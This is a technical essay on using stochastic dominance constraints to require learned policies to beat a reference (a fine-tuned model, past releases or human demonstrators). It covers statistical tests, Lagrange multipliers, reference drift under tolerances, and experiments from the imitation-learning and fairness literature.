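The simplest remedy for a lucky reference is to rerun it after selection and discard the scores used to select it. In the checkpoint example, this removes the average overstatement of 1.54 points, but the new score still has a standard error of one point. Hu and Tang tried a similar check, scoring the first and the latest instruction on 64 questions that were not used for selection. The bias in the reported gain disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. They estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

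Fresh runs correct for selection only until the developer uses them to pick another reference, at which point they become selection data too. Vincent and colleagues recommend fixing the number of runs and the starting conditions in advance, because stopping once the results look good invalidates ordinary confidence bounds. New runs on the old prompts also do not correct for having selected hard cases if the reference reliably fails on them. Some demonstrators may be unavailable for new runs, and a policy known only from logs has to be reconstructed before it can run again.

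Running both policies on the same tasks reduces noise in the estimated difference between them. If two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and are tested on separate questions, the variance of the difference is 0.32 per question. If they are tested on the same questions and exactly one of them is right on 10 percent of those, the variance is 0.10, so the developer needs less than a third as many questions for the same precision. Using the same questions doesn't reduce the variance if the models' successes on them are unrelated.

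For dominance, the developer can make this paired comparison at each threshold. In an example from *Betting on Bets*, one option returns 0 or 2/3 and the other returns 1/3 or 1, all with probability one half. If both options give their high returns on the same tasks, the second always returns more. If they give them on opposite tasks, the second returns more only half the time, and Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) expect a test to need more data. Pairing neither changes whether one distribution dominates the other nor corrects a biased choice of tasks.

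### The burden of proof

A test also needs a default decision for when the evidence is inconclusive. One option is to assume that the learned policy dominates the reference unless an objector can show a violation. With few episodes, this default lets bad policies through. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2016), in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement*, warn that practitioners sometimes mistake a failure to reject dominance for proof of it. The default would also give a developer who wants approval a reason to run fewer tests.

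The objector's task is at least statistically feasible. Arnold and colleagues' test works like a series of bets against dominance. At a threshold t, the objector starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on each pair of episodes. The bet wins if only the learned policy returns t or less, loses if only the reference does, and otherwise leaves the stake unchanged. If the learned policy dominates, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the objector can check the stake after every pair and stop once it reaches 20. The full test averages such bets over many thresholds. In one simulation, their test needed 110 observations on average to detect a violation, while sequential tests based on confidence bands needed 390 to 3,800.

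The other option is to put the burden of proof on the new policy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares robots' success rates this way, assuming that the new policy is no better than the baseline until the data show otherwise. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) applies the same default to whole distributions. This is the natural choice when a wrong approval could cause serious harm, but no sample can prove full dominance in general. A policy that dominates the reference stops doing so if it gains a one-in-a-billion chance of a return below the reference's worst, yet a thousand episodes would almost certainly look the same. A test that approves non-dominating policies at most 5 percent of the time can therefore approve the dominating policy only about 5 percent of the time. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues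 point out that no valid test does better than one that ignores the data and approves at random with that probability.

Confidence bands have the same problem. Suppose a developer runs 738 episodes of each policy, enough to bound both distribution functions within 0.05 in the relevant directions with 95 percent joint confidence. To prove an advantage at a threshold, the learned policy's share of returns at or below it must be at least 0.10 lower than the reference's. If fewer than 10 percent of the reference's returns fall that low, the gap cannot reach 0.10 even when none of the learned policy's returns do.

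A developer can get a usable test of dominance by choosing a limited range of thresholds in advance. Arnold and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a test can confirm dominance over that range if the learned policy beats the reference by some fixed amount at every threshold. The range must leave out the extreme lower tail, so the developer needs a separate limit on the rate of rare disasters.

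Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues instead propose testing whether the new policy is worse at only a small share of ranks. This is also feasible, but it treats all ranks alike. In one of their examples, the old results follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new ones have mean 0.337 and standard deviation 1.5. The new results are worse at exactly the lowest 25 percent of ranks. A limited range of thresholds is therefore better for a safety test, because the developer can see which bad outcomes it covers.

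## How a dominance constraint stops binding as policies and references change

Even when the reference is measured well, the constraint stops affecting training once the learned policy is better than the reference at every threshold. The policy can then decline to the reference's level without violating the constraint. Updating the reference at each release avoids this, but a moving reference can block later improvements or, if the constraint allows a tolerance, gradually get worse.

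### The multiplier as a utility function

Second-order dominance is one inequality for every threshold t: the learned policy's average shortfall, E[max(t − X, 0)], must not exceed the reference's, E[max(t − Y, 0)]. An optimizer can handle these inequalities by giving each threshold a weight λ(t) ≥ 0 and maximizing

J(π) + Σ λ(t) { E[max(t − Y, 0)] − E[max(t − X, 0)] }.

This expression is called the Lagrangian, and the weights are its multipliers. For a continuous range of thresholds, an integral replaces the sum. Each extra unit of shortfall at threshold t adds λ(t) to the policy's penalty, and the optimizer adjusts the weights until the policy meets every inequality.

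Collecting the weighted terms into one function makes the expression easier to interpret. Let

u(x) = −Σ λ(t) max(t − x, 0).

The Lagrangian is then J(π) + E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]. Each term of u rises with slope λ(t) until x reaches t and is flat afterwards, so u is non-decreasing and concave. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński showed that the multipliers of second-order dominance constraints are utility functions of this kind. The optimization determines u, so a developer who requires dominance does not have to choose it. Dai and colleagues interpret u as a worst case, since the solution must be preferable to the reference even under the least favorable u. For first-order dominance, u only has to be non-decreasing, so it can jump at a threshold.

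In *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, Haskell and Jain show how u changes individual decisions. Their decision-maker collects a reward r while a second quantity, z, must dominate a benchmark in the second order. The optimal policy acts as if its reward at each step were r + u(z), so u penalizes low values of z.

For example, suppose a learner can give a cautious response, with a return of 8, or a bold one, with a return of 0. Bold responses add one unit of helpfulness and cautious ones add none. The reference is the fine-tuned model, with equally likely returns of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If a fraction p of the learner's responses are bold, its average shortfall at threshold 2 is 2p. The fine-tuned model's is 0.4, so p can be at most 0.2. The limits at thresholds 4, 6 and 8 are looser (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5), so the optimizer chooses p = 0.2. A weight of 0.5 at threshold 2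 and zero elsewhere supports this choice, because it makes u(0) = −1, which cancels the helpfulness that a bold response adds.

With these weights, the average of u is −0.2 for both the learned policy and the fine-tuned model. Haskell and Jain prove that this equality always holds at the optimum. It follows from complementary slackness, the rule that the weight is zero at every threshold where the learned policy is strictly better.

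Developers can also write the constraint as a comparison of lower-tail averages. The multipliers are then weights on fractions of the worst episodes. *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (2025) notes their connection to standard risk measures.

### What a multiplier of zero hides

Policy A, with returns 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, has a smaller shortfall than the fine-tuned model at every threshold above 0. If returns cannot fall below 0, every weight in the Lagrangian is zero and only J remains. If J measures helpfulness and the returns measure safety, safety has no effect on the optimization until the constraint becomes tight at some threshold.

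Suppose a later policy, B, has returns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The table shows the shortfall allowed at several thresholds when the fine-tuned model is the reference, and how far below that limit the shortfalls of A and B are.

| Threshold | Allowed average shortfall | Slack of A | Slack of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
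| 10 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

B has less than half of A's slack at most of these thresholds, yet the multipliers are zero for both. Training could continue until the policy matched the fine-tuned model without violating the constraint, even though its average return would fall from 6.2 to 4. The fine-tuned model returns less than 3 in two out of five episodes, which A never does.

An optimizer will use up slack in a constraint whenever doing so improves the objective. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes an example from training steering vectors, which developers add to a language model's internal activations to change its behavior. The optimizer strengthened refusals of harmful requests while one constraint preserved the vector's intended effect. Early in training, the vector met this constraint with slack, and the constraint's multiplier fell. The optimizer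 then traded some of the intended effect for stronger refusals until the constraint became tight, and the multiplier rose again. This constraint limited a single quantity, but the same can happen at each threshold where a dominance constraint compares two distributions.

### Multipliers during training

Learning algorithms usually find a multiplier by small corrections. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard update. With the multiplier kept at zero or above, it is

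λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)),

where C is the policy's average cost, d is the limit and α is a step size. If α = 0.1, d = 10 and C = 8, the multiplier falls by 0.2 at each update and goes from 1 to 0 in five. If the cost then jumps to 12, the multiplier needs five more updates to return to 1, and the penalty is too weak in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues blame this lag for a cycle in which training alternates between violations and excessive caution.

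They also object to using one multiplier for every situation, because it tends to make a policy too cautious in safe states and too reckless in dangerous ones. A dominance constraint has a similar problem across thresholds. Chittepu and colleagues use one multiplier for the gap averaged over all quantiles, so we cannot tell from its value at which quantiles the learned policy's lead is small.

Some algorithms shrink the multiplier whenever they detect no violations. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), the multiplier loses at least a fixed fraction at each update if every sampled episode meets the constraint, though that condition rarely holds for long. With a fraction of 5 percent, less than 1 percent of the multiplier would remain after 100 updates. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for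 Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) warns that this shrinking removes the pressure to satisfy the constraint while that pressure is still necessary. Its remedy is a positive lower bound on the multiplier. If the bound is higher than the multiplier at the constrained optimum, any policy that minimizes the penalized cost also satisfies the constraint. But the penalty applies only to violations, so a similar bound for dominance would not stop A from falling to the fine-tuned model's level.

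A falling multiplier can also accompany real progress. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) trains models on images and text. Its initial model was too unsafe, and the multiplier soon reached its upper bound. The multiplier later oscillated, then declined to zero as training converged, while unsafe responses became steadily less likely. A developer who saw only the final zero could not tell by how much the model satisfied the constraint.

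If no policy can satisfy the constraint, the multiplier keeps growing. Suppose the reference is the hand-built controller, which always returns 5, and the learner can do no better than A. A's average shortfall at threshold 5 is 0.4, so with α = 0.1 the weight there grows by 0.04 at every update. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deliberately tested an impossible constraint by forbidding a simulated agent from ever touching the ground. The multiplier grew until the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. Normalizing the multipliers prevented the instability, even though the constraint was still impossible. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) similarly divides the whole objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause large training steps.

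*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) classifies states by how their multipliers behave. A state is inside the feasible region if its multiplier is zero, on the boundary if its multiplier is finite and positive, and infeasible if its multiplier grows to infinity. Because a computed multiplier can't reach infinity, *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning a vehicle's motion, treats a multiplier as infinite once it passes a chosen value.

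A high multiplier alone does not prove that a constraint is infeasible. The multiplier in *Safe RLHF-V* reached its bound and later came down. In the driving experiments of *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a policy never met its requirement to stay within the drivable area, even though the multiplier nearly reached its maximum of 1. Engineers therefore also need to check the violation.

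| Multiplier | Violation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | None | The constraint is slack |
| Steady and positive | Close to zero | The constraint binds |
| At its upper bound | Shrinking | The policy is still learning to comply |
| Growing, or stuck at its bound | Not shrinking | The constraint is infeasible, or training cannot find a policy that meets it |

This guide is less reliable when several constraints share a fixed total weight. In another run of the driving experiments, when collisions increased sharply, the optimizer raised the collision multiplier and lowered the drivable-area multiplier. A multiplier can thus fall because weight has shifted to another constraint. According to the same work, one infeasible constraint can also halt progress on the others.

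### Fixed and moving references

Slack can build up over many releases if the reference stays fixed, but it returns to zero after each release if the accepted policy becomes the new reference. If A becomes the reference, a later policy can no longer fall to B's level. Because exact dominance is transitive, every accepted policy still dominates the original reference.

The disadvantage of updating the reference is that an early choice can rule out a better policy later. Under second-order dominance, both A and the constant policy, which always returns 5, dominate the fine-tuned model. If the constant policy is developed first and becomes the reference, A fails because it sometimes returns 3, even though its average is higher by 1.2. If A is developed first, the constant policy fails because its average is too low. Which policy users get therefore depends on the order of development. A fixed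 reference would allow either policy, and also a change from A to the constant policy.

A moving reference can also block a large gain to prevent a small loss. A policy with returns 2, 8, 9, 9 and 10 averages 7.6 and easily passes against the fine-tuned model in both orders. It fails in both against A, because its worst return is 2 and A's is 3. Rejecting the policy is desirable if a return of 2 means serious harm, but the developer may want to allow some tolerance if it means a slightly clumsy answer.

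### Drift under a tolerance

A tolerance breaks transitivity. If each version may have a probability of a return of t or less that exceeds its predecessor's by δ, then after n updates the only guarantee is

P(Xₙ ≤ t) ≤ P(X₀ ≤ t) + nδ.

Suppose a return of t or less counts as a failure, the original policy fails with probability 0.05, and each update may raise the failure probability by up to δ = 0.02. Twenty updates can then raise it to 0.45. If every version is instead compared with the original policy, the probability never exceeds 0.07. A tolerance in return also accumulates, so a tolerance of 1 can lower the worst return by 20 over 20 updates.

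Ratio tolerances can drift even faster. Raising the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.07 multiplies it by 1.4, and eight increases by that factor bring it to 0.74, compared with 0.21 after eight steps of 0.02. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* points out that under a fixed ratio, the permitted absolute increase quickly becomes very large as the reference's risk rises.

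Medical researchers call this kind of drift bio-creep. It can occur in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. *A victim of its own progress* describes how drug B can pass against drug A, and drug C against drug B, while nobody checks how much of A's original benefit remains. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* adds that flaws in the comparison make such chains more likely. If 10 percent of participants switch to the other treatment, the two groups look more alike, and the chance of accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. Tight margins may not prevent this drift in practice, since the observational study *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* concludes that treatment effects can still degrade on average.

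Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated fixed and moving references. A manufacturer repeatedly proposed changes to a diagnostic classifier, and an automatic rule approved or rejected them. The rule required each change to improve either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), without lowering either rate by more than 0.05. The simulations compared only these two rates, not full distributions.

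In the first scenario, proposals deteriorated gradually. Each was worse by 0.025 on one rate and better by 0.0125 on the other, and the rate that worsened alternated from one proposal to the next. In the second, proposals improved at first and then alternated between decline and recovery. In the third, each proposal was 4 percentage points better than the approved version on both rates. The table gives specificity at the end of the first two scenarios and its average over the third.

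| Reference | Gradual decline, final | Alternating quality, final | Fast improvement, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Latest approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| All approved versions | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.682 |

The moving reference drifted downward in the first scenario, losing about 7 percentage points of specificity and a similar amount of sensitivity. The fixed reference worked in that scenario but did badly in the second, where it approved about 43 versions. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, the rule also approved versions that were worse than their predecessors, because they still met the standard set by the original.

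Comparing each proposal with all approved versions avoided both problems, but it delayed the approval of improvements. Part of this delay came from stricter statistical tests, so the simulation does not isolate the delay caused by the extra references.

### Limiting drift and lost gains

A developer can require each new version to pass the dominance test against both the original reference and the current one. The test against the original is redundant under exact dominance, but it limits the total drift when the test allows a tolerance. In the example, it keeps the failure probability at or below 0.07.

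Even with two references, later versions can undo an improvement. If one version lowers the failure probability to 0.01, later versions can raise it to 0.03, then 0.05, then 0.07, and pass both tests each time. Comparing with every approved version, as in the simulation by Feng and colleagues, would keep it at or below 0.03. Their rule tests against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so it can run every comparison at the same error level without correcting for multiple comparisons. Another approach is to evaluate several candidates together against one control. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for courses of treatment of different lengths and avoids bio-creep as long as all the lengths are in the same trial.

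A scheduled margin keeps the old reference but raises the standard as the policy improves. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* suggests adapting constraint thresholds during training as future work, partly so that policies can eventually satisfy stricter constraints. In the running example, the developer could start with no margin over the fine-tuned model and later require a margin of 1 at every position. The lowest acceptable returns would then be B's returns of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the average could fall no lower than 5. A margin of 2 would reject A. A separate margin at each position could preserve all of A's gains, but that would be the same as making A the reference.

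An absolute limit caps the failure probability at a fixed value, whatever the reference. With a limit of 0.10, the drift in the example stops during the third update, even if the reference moves. The limit also protects against a reference that was bad from the start. But on its own, it would let a policy's failure probability rise from 0.01 to 0.10, so it works best alongside a relative requirement.

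Medical trials give another reason for an absolute check. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial that can't distinguish good treatments from bad ones will find no difference, which in a non-inferiority trial can count as success. The European Medicines Agency therefore suggests adding a placebo group where possible, although withholding a proven treatment is often unethical. *A victim of its own progress* recommends a partial substitute, basing the margin on the older drug's original placebo trials. Developers of learned policies can usually add a third policy that they know is worse than the reference. If the test can't distinguish this policy from the reference, a pass by the new policy means little.

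Reporting the slack at each threshold would show a loss that does not appear in the multipliers. At threshold 4, for example, A uses 17 percent of the allowed shortfall and B uses 67 percent. A developer could investigate any release that loses half or more of its predecessor's slack at some threshold, though the report would not stop anyone from releasing a worse version. For second-order dominance, Lakshmanan and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the thresholds where the two shortfall curves have the same slope, meaning that both policies fall below those thresholds equally often. Their result does not extend to first-order dominance.

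Comparing a new policy with a reference's old results becomes unreliable if conditions have changed. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* (Julious, 2011) lists the corresponding assumption for drug trials, that the older treatment's effect is the same in the new trial as in the original one. Suppose a reference failed on 5 percent of last year's prompts and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, so a new policy may fail on up to 7 percent. If this year's prompts are harder and the reference now fails on 10 percent, a new policy that fails on 9 percent would be wrongly rejected. If the prompts are easier and the reference now fails on 1 percent, a policy that fails on 6 percent would be wrongly accepted. Rerunning the old reference on the new prompts corrects both errors, so developers need to keep old versions in working order. A rerun also raises the permitted failure rate when conditions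 get harder, but an absolute limit can keep it from rising too far.

Even fresh comparisons can mislead if the ranking of versions keeps changing. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. The rule that compared each proposal with all approved versions accepted some of them, and average specificity was 0.687, compared with 0.711 with no updates. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval of changes in between.

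## Experiments with human demonstrators as the reference

Developers who train a policy on recorded human behavior usually aim to match the demonstrators or beat their average. Ziebart and colleagues set a higher target, a policy at least as good as every demonstration on every cost feature. Later experiments kept the human reference but changed the criterion for beating it.

### Why no policy may beat everyone

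Suppose three drivers cover the same route, and a developer records two costs for each, time lost and harsh braking.

| Driver | Time lost | Harsh braking |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 6 |
| Smooth | 6 | 2 |
| Careless | 9 | 9 |

Suppose also that on this route the two costs always add up to at least 7. If the developer has recorded only the careless driver, every policy whose costs add up to exactly 7 beats the demonstrations. Adding the fast driver leaves only those that lose between 1 and 2 units of time. Adding the smooth driver leaves none, because a policy that beats both would need costs of at most 2 and 2. Ziebart and colleagues point out in their slides that the set of superhuman policies shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows and can become empty. More data therefore makes the requirement harder to meet, even if the new demonstrators are no better than the old ones.

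The first response is to set a percentage target, calling a policy γ-superhuman if it beats a random human demonstration on every feature with probability at least γ. A policy with costs of 2 and 5 beats the fast driver and the careless driver, so it scores 67 percent. A compromise with costs of 3.5 and 3.5 beats only the careless driver and scores 33 percent.

People themselves score low on this scale. Of two attempts drawn at random, at most one can beat the other (ties aside), so on average an attempt beats at most half of the others. With six unrelated features, it would beat only 1 in 64.

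### Subdominance

The percentage is hard to optimize directly because it jumps whenever the policy overtakes a demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimize subdominance, which changes smoothly as the policy gets closer. For one demonstration d, the version that adds up the features is

Σ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(π) − fₖ(d)) + 1),

where fₖ is the cost on feature k, π is the policy and αₖ is a positive slope. A feature contributes zero only if the policy beats the demonstration on it by at least 1/αₖ, which is the margin. With both slopes equal to 1, the compromise policy has the following subdominance.

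| Driver | From time lost | From harsh braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Smooth | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Careless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the compromise loses 1.5 more units of time than the fast driver, and the margin adds 1. The average over the three drivers is 1.67.

The careless driver adds nothing to the subdominance, because the policy beats that demonstration by more than the margin. If the careless driver's costs doubled to 18 and 18, the subdominance would stay at 1.67. The drivers' average cost on each feature would rise from 5.7 to 8.7, so a method that aimed to beat the average would have an easier target. Only demonstrations that the policy has not beaten by the margin affect training, much as only tight constraints have positive multipliers. Ziebart and colleagues call these demonstrations support vectors, after a similar idea in classification.

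In each round of training, the algorithm finds the optimal behavior under its current cost weights. It then identifies which demonstrations are support vectors for each feature, adjusts the slopes, and raises the weights of the features on which the behavior still falls short.

A policy with low subdominance does not always beat a high percentage of drivers. The policy with costs of 2 and 5 also has an average subdominance of 1.67, although it beats twice as many drivers as the compromise. If we instead choose the slopes that minimize each policy's subdominance, as training does apart from a small penalty on large slopes, the compromise has slightly lower subdominance (1.07 against 1.17). Ziebart and colleagues prove that the two goals agree under ideal conditions, when the learner knows the whole population of demonstrations and can replace each feature with any increasing function of it.

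They also prove two bounds on how often the policy beats new demonstrations. In the first, a policy trained on N demonstrations, S of them support vectors, is on average at least (1 − S/N)-superhuman. Removing a demonstration that is not a support vector leaves the policy unchanged, and the policy still beats that demonstration, so it could fail only on the S support vectors. With 200 demonstrations and 30 support vectors, the bound is 85 percent.

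The second bound uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the subdominance across the demonstrations. If μ is below 1,

γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − ((N² − 1)/N²) · σ²/(1 − μ)².

With N = 100 and μ = σ = 0.2, this gives about 93 percent. With μ = σ = 0.5, the right side is below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Both bounds assume that the new demonstrations come from the same population as the recorded ones.

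### Each demonstration, the average or the distribution

"Better than the demonstrators" can mean that a policy beats each demonstration, beats their average or dominates their distribution. The three drivers show how much the results of these tests can differ. The test in the last column requires the policy's distribution of total cost to first-order dominate the drivers' distribution for every weighting of time against braking.

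| Policy (time lost, harsh braking) | Demonstrations beaten | Beats the average | Dominates the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3.5, 3.5 | 33% | yes | no |
| Always 2, 5 | 67% | yes | no |
| 2, 5 or 5, 2 or 3.5, 3.5, equally likely | 56% | yes | yes |

The second policy beats the most demonstrations but fails the distribution test. For someone who cares only about braking, the drivers achieve a cost of 2 a third of the time, and the policy never does. The mixed policy passes because each of its three behaviors can be paired with a different driver whom it beats on both features. All three policies pass a second-order test, the first two because they are constant and their cost is below the drivers' average.

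### Pointing with a computer cursor

Ziebart and colleagues used human data to test the first meaning, beating each demonstration. Twenty people without motor impairments each performed 300 tasks in which they moved a cursor to a circle at least 200 pixels away. The six cost features were squared position (relative to the target), velocity and acceleration, each measured along the direct path and across it and summed over time. The researchers trained on 200 tasks and tested on the other 100.

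The learned policy beat 78 percent of the test demonstrations on all six features. The comparison method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, beat 50 percent. It fits penalty weights on the assumption that people are noisy but usually choose behavior with a lower penalty, then follows the best path under those weights. When the researchers removed the slowest demonstrations from its training data, its result rose to at most 72 percent.

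As the researchers removed more slow demonstrations from the training data, the subdominance method performed worse, because this removed support vectors that resembled the test data. Once they had removed 70 percent, the comparison method performed better. But when they filtered the test data in the same way, the subdominance method performed better at every level of filtering. A developer who discards weak demonstrations therefore changes the reference as well as the training data.

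A computer can also beat people easily on some features. For example, the policy had less sideways movement than any demonstration, so training put minimal weight on such features and concentrated on the trade-off between reaching the target early and moving slowly. The policy's 78 percent therefore depends mostly on the features where people were hard to beat.

### Fair decisions with a simulated decision-maker

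In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) applied subdominance to decisions about people. Developers of systems that make such decisions must trade accuracy against several kinds of fairness, which can be impossible to satisfy together. Memarrast et al. assume that human decisions roughly reflect an acceptable trade-off but contain errors, so they train a classifier to beat those decisions on every measure of accuracy and fairness at once.

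Although human decision-making motivates the work, algorithms made the reference decisions in the experiments. The researchers generated 50 sets of these decisions for each of two datasets by training existing fair classifiers on random parts of the data. The Adult dataset has 45,222 census records and is used to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, with groups defined by gender. COMPAS has 6,172 records and is used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with groups defined by race. In half the experiments, the researchers randomly flipped 20 percent of the labels and group memberships to imitate human error.

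The four measures were the error rate and three gaps between groups: in positive decisions, in error rates, and in how often a decision proved correct. The table shows the share of reference decision sets that each method beat on all four.

| Method | Adult, no noise | Adult, noise | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Optimizing several fairness measures | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
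| Post-processing for equal positive rates | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Post-processing for equal error rates | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
| Robust classifier, either fairness goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper also gives 94 percent for Adult without noise on the gap in positive decisions alone. If both figures came from the same run, the joint figure could be at most 94.)

The subdominance method is the only one that does well in all four columns. But the table also shows that the superhuman percentage depends strongly on the reference, so a developer cannot compare percentages across references of different quality. With noise, post-processing for equal positive rates got worse on all four measures on Adult, yet its score rose from 16 to 86 percent because the reference decisions worsened more. On COMPAS without noise, three methods scored 100 percent, so that reference was too weak to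 distinguish them.

Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier ignores any kind of fairness outside the chosen measures. It could also beat ill-intentioned decision-makers on every measure and still be unfair. If people can state the trade-off they want, the researchers expect a classifier trained for that trade-off to do better.

### What demonstrators find acceptable

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* treats demonstrations as acceptable rather than optimal behavior. It assumes that each demonstrator has a private weighting of the cost features and a maximum acceptable cost, both of which can change with skill or fatigue. Because the demonstration meets this limit, a policy that is no worse on any feature meets it too, even though the weights and the limit remain unknown.

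The work tested this on five simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and moving three kinds of legged robots. For each task, a deliberately imperfect trained policy supplied 100 demonstrations. The comparison methods included behavioral cloning, which predicts the demonstrator's next action; GAIL and AIRL, which train against a classifier trained to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator; and T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations.

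The first measure divides the rate at which the learned policy beats demonstrations on every feature by the rate at which a random demonstration does. The main version of the new method, which trains in the simulator, scored above 1 on all five tasks, from 1.03 on the lunar lander to 2.64 on the pole. No comparison method was as consistent, though some scored much higher on particular tasks. GAIL scored 6.40 on the hopping robot but zero on the lander and the walking robot, and cloning scored 8.73 on the walking robot.

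These ratios also limit how high the actual rates can be. Cloning can beat at most 100 percent of the walking demonstrations, so a random demonstration beats at most 1/8.73 of the others, or 11.5 percent. The main version's ratio of 1.44 on walking means that it beats at most 16.5 percent of the demonstrations. The policy met this standard more often than a typical demonstration did, but not for most demonstrations.

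T-REX's results show why a high average return is different from dominating the demonstrators. It kept the pole upright almost perfectly, with a return of 199 out of 200, but it moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had, and its ratio was 0.04.

In one further test, non-experts supplied the demonstrations by using a game controller to land the spacecraft. Their returns ranged from −419 to 303.

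| Source of landings | Average return |
|---|---|
| Human players | 173 |
| Main version of the new method | 193 |
| Its four other versions | −487 to 6 |
| Five comparison methods | −569 to −75 |

Of the ten methods, only the main version of the new method exceeded the players' average, so the result depends heavily on the training method. This comparison uses averages, but the spread of the policy's returns suggests how it would do on dominance tests. The standard deviation was only 5, so the policy probably never matched the players' best landings and would fail a first-order test. It would probably pass a second-order test, since its returns were nearly constant and above the players' average.

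The experiments also varied the quality of the artificial demonstrations by removing the best or worst 10 to 40 percent. On most tasks, the new method earned higher returns than the other methods as quality fell, but T-REX did better on one of the running robots.

### A policy that looks better because it fails early

A policy can beat a demonstration on every listed cost and still fail at the task. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* gives an example in which each step adds 10 to the cost until the task succeeds. A person who succeeds after four steps has a cost of 40, and a slower policy that succeeds after six has a cost of 60. A policy that fails after three steps has a cost of only 30, because the failure ends the episode. If we instead count every episode as seven steps long and keep adding 10 per step after a failure, the costs become 40, 60 and 70, and the failed episode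 has the highest cost.

The lander results show a similar conflict between the costs and the task. One version of the method learned cost features from demonstrations labeled acceptable or unacceptable. With the artificial demonstrations, it had the highest acceptability ratio of all methods, 2.24, but its average return was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrators. Given such a low return, the high ratio cannot mean that people would accept these landings. Ending episodes early is one possible cause of the mismatch.

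### Dominating the demonstrators' distribution

If skilled people solve a task in different ways, a single compromise may suit none of them. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the learned policy to dominate the distribution of rewards in the demonstrations across a range of reward functions. The method pairs the policy's behaviors with demonstrations using optimal transport, which matches two sets with the least total mismatch, and then trains on the pairs.

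Pairing makes the requirement easier to meet than if the policy had to beat every demonstrator at once. In the driving example, no policy can beat both the fast driver and the smooth driver on one trip, but a policy that drives fast on some trips and smoothly on others can beat each of them in turn. Pairing also preserves different driving styles, which matching average reward may not do.

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, measured dominance directly, using a simulated robot that travels from a start to a goal. Two rankers preferred short paths, but only one wanted to avoid certain gray regions. The reference was a policy cloned from demonstrations that reflected both preferences, so the new policy had to improve on a copy of the demonstrators rather than the demonstrators themselves. The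 training method moves probability from one path to another only if neither ranker objects.

To test dominance, the researchers drew 100 paths from each policy and counted how many could be paired one-to-one so that the ranker preferred the new policy's path in each pair. All 100 can be paired this way exactly when the new policy's path wins at every position after both sets are sorted by the ranker's preference. The table also gives the average change in reward, in standard deviations of the original policy's reward.

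| Method | Pairs won, ranker 1 | Pairs won, ranker 2 | Change in reward, ranker 1 | Change in reward, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing a weighted sum of both rewards | 79.0% | 36.4% | +0.84 | −0.40 |
| Self-play on preferences | 100% | 41.0% | +1.80 | −0.22 |
| Dominance method | 100% | 98.8% | +0.62 | +0.44 |

Self-play produced the largest gain under an equal mixture of the two rewards (1.77, against 1.09 for the dominance method), so it would be selected if methods were compared by average gain. But it made the second ranker worse off. The dominance method improved results for both rankers, although the first gained less than under self-play. At 98.8 percent, the dominance method still fell slightly short of strict dominance in the sample.

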